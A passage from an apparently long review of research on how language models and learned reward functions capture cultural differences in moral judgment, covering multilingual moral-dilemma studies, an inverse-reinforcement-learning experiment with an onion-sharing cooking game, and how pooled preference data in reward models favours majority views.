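The average errors were among the largest for stealing, taking bribes and wife-beating, which people nearly everywhere condemn, and smaller for euthanasia and the death penalty, on which countries disagree. This suggests that much of the error doesn't come from missing information about particular countries, since a model probably has enough information to predict that people in Peru disapprove of theft. More likely, the model's rescaled scores don't extend as close to −1 as the survey scores do, which makes the error greatest for the most widely condemned acts.

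The researchers suggest that models fit Western opinion better, but the results by country are uneven. Falcon 40B, for instance, did well in parts of the Middle East. A study that queried a model in each country's own language provides clearer evidence of a better fit with Western opinion.

### Evidence of compression in small models

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared the variance between countries in the World Values Survey with the variance in scores from five models. The survey variance was 0.075, and the models' variances ranged from 0.004 for BLOOM to 0.021 for Qwen. For Pew's questions, the survey variance was 0.138, and the models' variances were between 0.006 and 0.032.

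The researchers tested versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen with at most 774 million parameters. Even Delphi had 11 billion. Their result is therefore evidence about small models, some of them several years old, although they write about "current" language models.

It is also unclear whether compression correctly describes what went wrong. GPT-2 Large had a variance of 0.015, which corresponds to a relative spread of about 0.45. In the correlation study, which used the same prompts, its correlation with the World Values Survey was only 0.007. A forecaster with so little information should give every country almost the same score, so GPT-2 Large's scores vary too much for how little they predict. However, the exact ratio means little because log-probability differences and survey ratings have different units.

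Comparing which behaviours countries disagree about doesn't require model scores and survey answers to be in the same units. If a model captures cultural disagreement, its scores should vary more between countries for homosexuality, on which the surveys differ greatly, than for theft. None of the five models showed a significant correlation between the variation in its scores and the variation in the surveys, and Qwen and BLOOM ranked homosexuality among the topics with the most agreement. The researchers also asked whether people in two named countries judge a topic similarly, and every model was right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The models therefore seem more likely to lack knowledge about the countries than to predict the right differences but make them too small.

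Both studies miscalculated the survey scores by replacing missing answers and "don't know" with 0 before averaging, although the survey's scale starts at 1. If 90% of a sample gave an average answer of 5 and the other 10% did not answer, the average falls to 4.5, which is 0.11 lower after rescaling to the range −1 to 1. Countries where more people avoid a sensitive question therefore appear stricter than they are, and a model could score worse for predicting their views correctly.

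### The lessons people draw from stories

Larger models can also show too little variation when the prompt names a country. Wu and Piper (2026) tested this in *Lessons Without Borders?* with the morals that readers take from stories. In their example, the fable of the ant who refuses to share food with the grasshopper, one reader may conclude that hard work pays off and another that those who have plenty should share.

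The researchers chose one novel from each of 14 countries and translated its Wikipedia summary into all 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, which gave 588 human answers. The researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. They then compared the morals by semantic similarity, a score that is higher when two texts are closer in meaning.

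The two large models wrote morals close in meaning to the human ones, and people who compared them preferred the models' morals. But the models' answers varied much less across languages than human answers did, and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values.

The morals people wrote differed little between languages. Morals from people with different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which was not quite statistically significant. Most of the variation was between individuals rather than languages. A model that writes almost the same moral every time would therefore vary less across languages than people do, even if it reproduced the small cultural difference correctly. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output. This could exaggerate the gap between people and models,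 although they checked that their results held with those answers included.

A more recent model can give very different answers for different countries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, told Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a 2026 model, to judge 500 answers to questions about public issues as people from ten national backgrounds would. Its verdicts as an Arab and as a German agreed in fewer than 70% of cases. A model could produce such differences from stereotypes alone, so only a comparison with people from those countries could show whether the differences are accurate or, as with Model 2, assigned to the wrong countries.

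### Default answers in each country's language

To study defaults, researchers can leave the country out of the prompt and change only the language. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They used the wording from the surveys' questionnaires in each language and asked every question ten times. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the answers by how many people had filled in the questionnaire in each language.

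The answers differed between languages, but they matched the population's views best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The researchers then measured the distance between each pair of countries A and B over the n questions both had answered:

d(A, B) = √[(1/n) Σ (a_i − b_i)²]

Here a_i and b_i are the two countries' average answers to question i. The researchers computed the distance once from the surveys and once from the model's answers. The two distances would be about equal if the model preserved the differences between countries. WEIRD countries were closer to much of the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances among WEIRD countries, and among the others, mostly stayed the same or grew slightly. A single figure for relative spread could hide this pattern, because it averages over pairs of countries whose distances changed in different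 ways.

The pattern also depended on the subject:

| Type of act | Examples | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of civic duty | Tax cheating, bribery | Condemned in nearly every language, with little variation |
| Personal and bioethical matters | Abortion, divorce, euthanasia | Clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries |
| Public order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | Mixed errors in WEIRD countries, more consistent errors elsewhere |
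| Political violence | | More accepted than in the surveys, and more varied |

The compression comes mainly from personal and bioethical matters, where survey answers from WEIRD countries differ most from those elsewhere. Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of the model's errors on these matters. They describe the model as more restrictive than people in non-WEIRD countries, but also as close to WEIRD levels, which are more permissive. Their results therefore support claims about the size of these errors but not their direction.

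Part of the compression arises because the test uses language to stand for country. The surveys used only Arabic in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Tunisia, so the model's scores for all four are identical. In Kenya, 86% of questionnaires were in English, so most of Kenya's score comes from the same answers as the American score. This method would be an unfair test of what the model knows about Kenya, but it is a realistic test of the model's defaults, since a user in Nairobi who writes in English and doesn't mention Kenya gets the same answer as a user in Ohio.

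Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, ran a similar test with the Moral Machine's dilemmas. They translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini. To get a definite choice, they ended each prompt with the start of an answer, so that the model only had to complete the phrase "it should save". For each language they recorded how often a model spared humans over pets, the young over the old, and so on for six preferences. Misalignment is the distance between these six numbers and the human ones:

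MIS = √[Σ (h_i − m_i)²]

The score can range from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6. A score of 0.6 means a typical difference of about 25 percentage points on each preference, so even those models were not very close.

GPT-4o mini had the worst score, although it had the highest correlation with Pew's averages when the prompt named the country. It tended to turn preferences into rules, such as always sparing humans over pets. Like Delphi's single verdicts, such rules hide differences between populations whose majorities agree. They also exaggerate how strongly each population holds the preference.

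For most models, Jin and colleagues found no significant relationship between misalignment and a language's number of speakers, even though languages with fewer speakers usually provide less text to learn from. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. This seems to conflict with the Western advantage that Vicario and colleagues found, but the two studies used different questions and mostly different models. Countries largely agree about the direction of each preference on the Moral Machine, unlike on abortion, so a model can do fairly well there in a language without having learned anything specific about its speakers.

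### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a user asks in Chinese and gets a different verdict, the cause may be the language of the question or the language of the reasoning. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two by also testing mismatched cases, such as an English question with Chinese reasoning. In one dilemma, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict was against the parents when the story and the reasoning were in English, but in their favor when both were in Chinese.

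The researchers used 847 quarrels from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 dilemmas they adapted from a Chinese collection. They translated each set into the other language. Nine models, mostly from 2025 and including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, completed all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of guilty verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the story language. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same.

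But for every model, the language of reasoning changed only about 0.6 to 1.2 times as many individual verdicts as the language of the story did. The likely explanation is that changing the story's language pushes some verdicts towards guilt and others towards innocence, which mostly cancel out in the average, while changing the language of reasoning pushes more of them the same way. When both were in Chinese, most models were more lenient.

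Li and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to each model's verdicts, with terms for considerations such as harm, loyalty and equality. The difference between languages was mainly in b, the baseline in the formula for group judgments. The weights kept nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. A change in b is the easiest difference for a developer to correct.

The study doesn't show that Chinese people are more lenient, so it doesn't settle whether the models' shift toward leniency in Chinese should be corrected. Nearly all the models were more lenient than the human verdicts in both sets of dilemmas, so the shift usually took them further from those verdicts. The cause of the shift is also uncertain. The instruction for Chinese reasoning told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which may have led it to play a role. Its reasoning in Chinese was also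 about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to come with more lenient verdicts. When the researchers asked the models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the shift shrank but did not disappear.

### Judgments collected in six languages

Translated dilemmas carry over the assumptions of the people who wrote them, so *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset of judgments that people gave in their own language, covering Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A 2026 revision tests 13 models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both from that year. All 13 are open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest systems of 2026.

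The researchers report F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Language | F1 against judgments from its own speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models therefore matched English speakers much better than Hindi speakers, and translation can't explain the difference. Testing the models in the language of the original judgments doesn't always help either. On a separate set of dilemmas with Chinese judgments, the models did best in Russian, at 0.51, and did slightly better in English than in Chinese.

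Differences in values may not explain the whole gap. If each dilemma has two about equally common answers, guessing would score about 0.5, so 0.32 suggests that some models had a more basic problem with the task in Hindi, perhaps misunderstanding the dilemma or not giving a usable answer. Hindi speakers may also have disagreed more among themselves about their dilemmas, which would make the majority's answer harder to predict.

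Farid and colleagues also investigated where the models' reasoning might come from by searching the training data of OLMo 2, an openly documented model trained mainly on English, for phrases that matched its answers. When the matching text came from an identifiable web page, it was usually in the same language as the answer (89% of cases for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). Only about 3% of the words in the English answers were part of an exact match, so the model rarely copied. Matching phrases don't prove that a page influenced an answer, but the results suggest that a model can draw on Chinese text to write in Chinese without making the judgments that Chinese people would.

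In most of the languages, the explanations from the best-performing model, Qwen3.5 27B, appealed mainly to consequences. Hindi was the exception, with more appeals to duty. Another language model classified the explanations, but an expert who checked 40 of them mostly agreed with its classifications.

### Using what a model knows about a country

A developer might try to improve a model's default answers by adding the user's country to every prompt. This can work only as well as the model knows that country's moral views. According to Farid and colleagues, Ramezani and Xu found in 2025 that models' own moral judgments differed from the norms the models inferred for 75 countries. The problems were greater for non-Western countries, where a correction would matter most.

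Accurate knowledge of a country's moral views is only a limited guide to what an individual user believes. Most disagreement about abortion, for example, is within countries, so an assistant that assumed every Brazilian user held the average Brazilian view would be wrong about many of them, even if it captured the differences between countries perfectly. Farid and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Russo and colleagues, which found that models match people's judgments less well when people disagree. On such questions, an assistant could describe how opinion divides in the user's country, or ask what the user thinks, before giving advice.

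## An agent that learns altruism by watching two cultural groups

The models described so far learned from verdicts, hypothetical choices or text. A developer could instead watch what people do and infer the values that would explain it. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with a cooking game, fitting one model to White Americans and another to Latino Americans. The model fitted to Latino players put a higher value on helping, and a program that used it also gave away more money in a second, simulated task than a program that used the other model. No people took part in that task, so the study doesn't show whether either model predicts how its own group would behave there.

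### Inferring a reward function from choices

The method is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation and action, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The data record the action a person took in each state. For a cook, the state might include where she is standing and what she is holding. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) recommends the method for tasks that people do easily but would struggle to specify, such as driving.

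A popular version assumes that people mostly choose well but make random mistakes. Let τ be a path, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, and let x(τ) be the list of its features, added up over all its steps. If chance plays no part in what happens, the probability that someone takes path τ is:

P(τ) = exp(w · x(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(w · x(τ′))

Here w is the list of weights, so w·x(τ) is the path's total reward. The sum in the denominator runs over every path the person could have taken.

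Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed paths most probable. In practice, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, the weight on a feature goes up if people's paths contain more of it than the model predicts, and down if they contain less. When only two paths are possible, the formula reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their totals, the form Kim and colleagues used for the Moral Machine.

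### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose a cook puts four onions out of five in her own pot and leaves the fifth on a counter for her neighbour. If these are the only two paths, the model fits her behaviour exactly when the total for sharing is 1.39 below the total for cooking. The totals could be 0 for sharing and 1.39 for cooking, or 5 and 6.39. This ambiguity is harmless because adding the same amount to every path's total never changes a choice.

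Other ambiguities matter more. For example, sharing an onion first puts it on the counter and then in the neighbour's hands. If the neighbour always picks it up, the data determine only the sum of the reward weights on these two results. A model that rewards onions on the counter therefore predicts the same behaviour in this kitchen as one that rewards onions in the neighbour's hands. If the neighbour couldn't reach the counter, the first model would still reward leaving onions there, even though this would help nobody.

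Gleave and Toyer note that such disagreements may appear only in states that the people being watched never reached. More data of the same kind would not settle them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch say that watching people pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments can remove much of the ambiguity, provided the model of how people choose is correct.

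That proviso is hard to satisfy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note that behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they plan. A cook who never shares may not care about his neighbour, or he may care but be too busy to notice her. At the extreme, someone who always does the best thing for a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. They show that neither observing people in more environments nor preferring simple explanations rules out such absurd readings. The developer has to assume something about how people plan, and observation alone can't justify that assumption.

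### Sharing onions in a video game

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults living in the United States through three online platforms in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino participants to help more because earlier research describes Latinos as more collectivistic.

All participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooking against the clock. A player earned 10 points by putting three onions in a pot and delivering the soup. In the first round, the participant's onions were close to the stove, while a cook in the next kitchen had to walk much further for hers. Whenever she passed the counter between the kitchens empty-handed, a call for help appeared. The participant could leave an onion on the counter for her, but this left time for fewer soups of their own in the 60-second round. Pay didn't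 depend on the score, so helping cost no money. Participants didn't know that the other cook was a bot.

In the preprint *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The reported test statistic implies that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variance in helping, so nearly all the variation was within the groups. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained 8%.

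People's behaviour also changed within minutes. In the second round, participants worked in the worse kitchen, and a random half of them got onions from the bot next door. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others behaved much as before. The difference between White and Latino participants was statistically significant only in the first round, the one the researchers used to fit their models. The Yasawans' judgments shifted too, since they judged failed attempts more harshly after a short task about thoughts. In both cases, the developer has to decide which moment best represents the group.

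### Fitting a model to each group

The researchers extracted 2,958 short paths from the first round. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when the onion went into the pot or onto the counter. On 476 of the paths, the participant shared the onion. (That is more than one shared onion for every two soups that the rest could have made, so the averages of 0.14 and 0.24 may really be fractions of all onions.)

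The researchers described each state with 18 numbers, such as the player's position and whether there was an onion on the counter. A small neural network, rather than a weighted sum, turned these numbers into a reward. The network started with arbitrary settings. A program learned to play for the network's rewards, and the researchers' software compared how often the program and the human players visited each state. The software then adjusted the network to reduce the difference and repeated the process.

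Oliveira and colleagues did this separately for the Latino and White players. They also fitted two reference models, one to sharing paths only and one to cooking paths only. For each model, they divided the average reward along a sharing path by the average reward along a cooking path. This ratio was higher for the Latino model than for the White model, and both ratios fell between those of the reference models. Both groups' models gave a high reward for onions in the player's own pot. The Latino model gave more reward than the White model for an onion on the counter and for the other cook holding one.

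The Latino model also had the higher ratio in six new kitchens, where sharing took fewer steps than cooking, more steps, or about the same number. The difference between the models therefore persists in new layouts. But no people played in these kitchens, so the result doesn't show that either model predicts what people would do in them.

### From onions to money

The second task, "Keep or Donate", replaces onions with money. A program, or agent, starts with 5 units, and a poorer agent starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both have expenses of 1 or 2 units, and the first agent can either keep its balance or donate 1 unit. Every 6 to 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the poorer agent receives 2.

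To apply the kitchen rewards here, the researchers matched features by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". The agents then received these rewards, with a penalty of 1 for running out of money:

| Model fitted to | Reward when the other agent has money | Reward when it has money itself |
|---|---|---|
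| Cooking paths only | 0 | 1 |
| White players | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino players | 0.27 | 1 |
| Sharing paths only | 1 | 1 |

Each agent learned by trial and error how to collect the most reward. Over 100 runs, the agent with the Latino players' values donated more often than the one with the White players' values. The agents tended to donate when their own balance was high and the other's was depleted. The agent with the Latino players' values still donated more when the researchers made the task longer or changed the probability of the larger expense.

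This result follows almost directly from the table. If a donated unit keeps the other agent in money for about one step, it earns the first agent 0.27 and the second 0.08. If the donor later runs short because of it, the loss is at least 1. So the first agent gains by donating only when its chance of needing the unit is below roughly 27%, and the second only when its chance is below roughly 8%. All else equal, we would expect the first agent to donate more. Only the claim that the value of an onion in someone else's hands carries over to money could have failed, and the researchers built that in when they matched the features.

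The researchers did not compare either agent's donations with those of people from either group. They acknowledge this and suggest testing whether Latino and White participants differ in the donation game as the agents do. If they don't, the researchers write, the AI is "culturally misaligned". As a reason for concern, they cite a finding that Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

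A proper test of transfer would use both models to predict both groups' donations. If the White model predicted Latino participants' donations as well as the Latino model did, which could easily happen when the groups overlap so much, there would be little reason to fit separate models. In a press release (University of Washington, 2025), senior author Rajesh Rao says he thinks the approach would scale with more data, and that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The study shows that the fitting procedure can detect a difference in average behaviour, but it does not yet show that the fitted values would serve people in another setting.

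### Whether the groups differed in values

Women made up 78% of the White participants but 52% of the Latino participants, and men helped more than women. Oliveira and colleagues report that this gender effect was twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. If so, the imbalance could account for about a third of the raw gap in helping. The Latino participants still helped significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But the paths used to fit the models seem to reflect the imbalance, so part of the difference between 0.27 and 0.08 may come from gender.

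Skill at the game could also affect the results. Someone who shares one onion and delivers one soup gets a higher score for helping than someone who shares one onion and delivers three soups, although both gave the same amount. A practised player may also notice calls for help sooner and lose less time by answering them. The fitting procedure assumes that both groups plan equally well, so it would treat any difference in skill or attention as a difference in reward.

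Participants may have seen the situation differently too. One who suspected the other cook was a bot had no reason to be kind to it, and one who took literally the instruction to make as many soups as possible may have thought sharing was against the rules. These would be differences in x, the description of the case, rather than in the weight they put on other people's welfare. The researchers didn't ask participants about their beliefs or intentions towards the other cook.

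Even if the groups really differ in their willingness to share onions, that would be narrow evidence about moral conduct, because the game offered one way to help and little was at stake. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the groups might change if helping cost money. The sample also limits what can be concluded about culture from the study, since all the participants lived in the United States and "Latino" covers people with roots in many countries.

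Later work goes beyond fitting one average to each group chosen in advance. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns from preferences between alternatives and estimates separate value systems for different groups within a society, where earlier methods combined everyone's into one. The paper also notes that working implementations of value learning are still scarce. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies related methods to individual agents.

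### What people do and what they think right

People don't always do what they think they should. A participant who kept every onion may have thought she ought to help but wanted a high score more. Another may have shared out of habit, or because the exclamation mark annoyed him, without thinking it was required. The model gives each of them a reward function that explains their behaviour, but moral conviction is only one influence on that behaviour. The reward function may therefore not match their endorsed values, the ones they would stand by on reflection.

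Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that no description of what is can by itself establish what ought to be. To treat the fitted reward as what people value, a developer has to assume that people act on their values, or specify how far their actions depart from them. The assumption is fairly safe for a cook who wants soup, but much less safe when doing the right thing requires sacrifice, which is often when people most want advice.

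Behaviour has an advantage over stated judgments. People can say they would help a stranger without sacrificing anything, and they may say it to protect their reputation. Giving up soups in a timed game is at least a small sacrifice. Behaviour can also reveal habits that people have never put into words, which is why Oliveira and colleagues compare their agents to children who learn by watching adults.

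But children also pick up their elders' faults, and Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent could likewise learn prejudice and discrimination if these are common in the group it watches. They suggest filters to block behaviour that breaks the law or a society's principles. As with the changes to Delphi, the standard for these filters would have to come from outside the data.

The researchers could easily have asked participants afterwards how many onions a player in their position ought to share. If both groups gave the same answer, the difference in how much they shared would seem to reflect habit, skill or self-interest more than moral belief. If people in both groups said they should have shared more than they did, an assistant that copied their behaviour would be less generous than either group thinks right.

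## Preference data and public input for chat assistants

Companies that build chat assistants usually learn people's values by showing them two answers to the same message and asking which is better, rather than by observing how they play a game. They then train the assistant to write answers like the ones people chose. These raters are the source population, and the assistant's users are the target population. Researchers have tried to reduce the mismatch between the two populations by recruiting raters in more countries, fitting different models to different groups, and asking the public to state principles instead of choosing between answers.

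### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model is a program that gives each possible answer a score. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same message, the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry formula, is that:

P(a rater chooses a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

This is the logistic function again, applied to a difference in scores, so a gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%. As with the Moral Machine models, the developer chooses the parameter values that make the actual choices most probable, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A choice the model assigned a probability of 90% contributes a term of 0.11 to this average, and one it assigned 10% contributes 2.30, so fitting mostly corrects the model's worst predictions. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers with high scores. The whole process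 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

These choices, like the Moral Machine's forced choices, carry no information about baseline permissiveness. A rater who finds both answers offensive may make the same choice as one who finds both excellent. The formula also has no term for who the rater is.

### Pooling raters from two countries

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she may refuse to lend money to her brother. One answer tells her that she may refuse, and the other that she should help him if she can. In country A, 75% of raters prefer the first answer, but in country B only 15% do. The developer combines all the choices without recording where the raters live. (These numbers are invented.)

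| Raters from country A | All raters who prefer "you may refuse" | Fitted score gap | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 0.53 | You may refuse |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | You should help |
| 20% | 27% | −0.99 | You should help |

In the first row, the model correctly predicts that 63% of the pooled raters prefer the first answer, but this figure is wrong for both countries. An assistant trained to get the highest score will tend to give that answer every time, rather than 63% of the time. A woman in country B then gets advice that 85% of the raters there would reject. Collecting more choices in the same proportions wouldn't help her. If fewer than about 58% of the raters came from country A, the assistant would give everyone the other answer.

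Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

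The example also shows that a choice between two answers doesn't reveal how much the rater cares. If mentioning the grant takes 1 unit of benefit from each of the 80% who are well off and gives 10 units to each of the other 20%, mentioning it is better on average by 1.2 units. The raters would still vote against it by four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

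### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a reward model fitted to raters' pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the voting rule described earlier with the Moral Machine models. Here an answer's count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give any answer any score.

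At the best fit, the model correctly predicts each answer's total wins against all its rivals. It predicts more wins for an answer with a higher score, so the answers with the most wins must also have the highest scores.

A third possible answer is that the woman should lend her brother part of the money. Suppose that 60% of raters rank refusing first, lending part second, and lending it all last, while the other 40% rank lending part first, lending it all second, and refusing last.

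| Answer | Average share who prefer it to another answer | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 60% | 0 |
| Lend part | 70% | 0.31 |
| Lend it all | 20% | −1.24 |

"Lend part" gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that 58% of raters would choose it over "refuse", but only 40% do. As in the earlier Borda example, removing the last option would reverse the result, so the minority's influence on the assistant depends partly on which answers the developer includes.

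Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the result also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer lending all the money over lending part of it, their real favourite, "refuse", would get the highest score.

As a partial remedy, they propose a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that raters applied different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the model, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. A developer can therefore detect that information is missing without any labels. In this test, the missing information was the raters' instructions rather than their culture, and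 knowing that raters disagree doesn't tell a developer which answer suits a particular user.

### Ratings from 75 countries

To separate the preferences of different groups, developers need to know who gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used an online platform to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers encouraged them to raise subjects that mattered to them or that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers from 1 to 100. The dataset links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

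The ranking of the models changed with the raters. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, one version of Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings. The ranking also changed with the subject, and some models did well on controversial topics but badly on ordinary requests. Participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in any other region, so the choice of raters affects which questions the data cover as well as which answers are preferred.

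In another test, the researchers picked the model that a sample of people rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited everyone else. When the sample included only American men, the results for the American population tended to be worse than with a representative sample of the same size. When it included only white Americans, the results were better on average for the whole population but worse for people who were not white.

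No model suited most people. Americans chose even their most popular model only 45% of the time, although they had at most four answers to choose from.

The dataset is much more varied than most, but all the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The American and British samples had at least 300 people each, which left at most 900 for the rest of the world.

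### Choosing among answers that are too similar

Raters can express a preference only between the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that he is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the data can't show this difference, however many religious raters take part. In the formula for group judgments, the feature x then has the same value for every answer, so it cancels out and nobody can estimate its weight.

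To find out how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests in a local language, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and picked one of four answers. The researchers had edited three of the answers to reflect different values. Some contrasted religious and traditional values with secular ones, and others contrasted economic and physical security with individual autonomy. The fourth was a standard answer from Llama 3.3.

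People varied widely within each of the five countries. Most preferred a balance, but a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. The 21 language models tested nearly always leaned towards secular values and autonomy when they answered in English. When a model answered the same request four times, in 60–80% of cases none of its answers favoured tradition, or none favoured security.

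Zhang and colleagues report that the models matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure is the share of people whose average choices were at least as secular, and at least as favourable to autonomy, as the lowest model scores on each scale. It measures how far the models' values overlap with people's, not how many people liked the answers.

Their solution is to ask a model for four answers at once that represent diverse values, instead of asking for each answer separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that favoured security rose from 30% to 53%. The models evidently could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

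The researchers then tested whether more varied answers help a model learn. They took the opening messages from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick the answer that best reflected a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on choices among PRISM's original answers hardly changed, even though 21 different models had written those answers. Models fine-tuned on choices among the more varied answers reflected the chosen value better than the original model in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o made the choices, the results show what a model could learn from consistent raters rather than how well it would learn from real people.

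They used the same approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 opening messages, so developers can measure disagreement directly instead of inferring it from different people's answers to different questions. But the dataset covers only five countries, and asking for "diverse values" can only produce values that the model associates with that phrase, which might not include a duty that matters in a Yasawan village.

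### Region and personal values

Knowing a rater's country may be less useful than knowing their values. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive social media comments were. The countries spanned eight regions, including Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and a region of Arab countries. Each participant rated 40 comments and filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

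Participants in some regions were significantly more sensitive to offensive language than those in others, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and socio-economic status. But participants' moral values explained their ratings much better than region did. Differences in these values, especially care and purity, also accounted for part of the difference between regions.

This fits the survey evidence on killing, where most disagreement was within countries. It suggests that a reward model should use a person's values if it can learn them, and their country only when little else is known about them. However, the size of the contrast may be misleading. The same people supplied the values and the ratings, so someone who tends to choose the high end of any scale would seem both more moral and more easily offended. All the participants also read English well, so they probably differ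 less across regions than the general population does.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

A group-conditioned reward model gives a score r(a, g) that depends on both the answer a and the group g. A developer can build one by adding the group's name to the model's input, or by fitting a separate copy of the model to each group. Because most groups supply little data, developers usually start from a general model and adjust it for each group, which resembles partial pooling.

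*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven countries in PRISM: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The method starts with a general reward model and drops many of the choices that this model already predicts, since they reveal little about the country. It then gives less weight to choices to which the general model assigns a very low probability. If the model gives a rater's choice a probability p below 50%, the basic weight is p/(1 − p), which is 0.67 when p is 40% and 0.11 when p is 10%.

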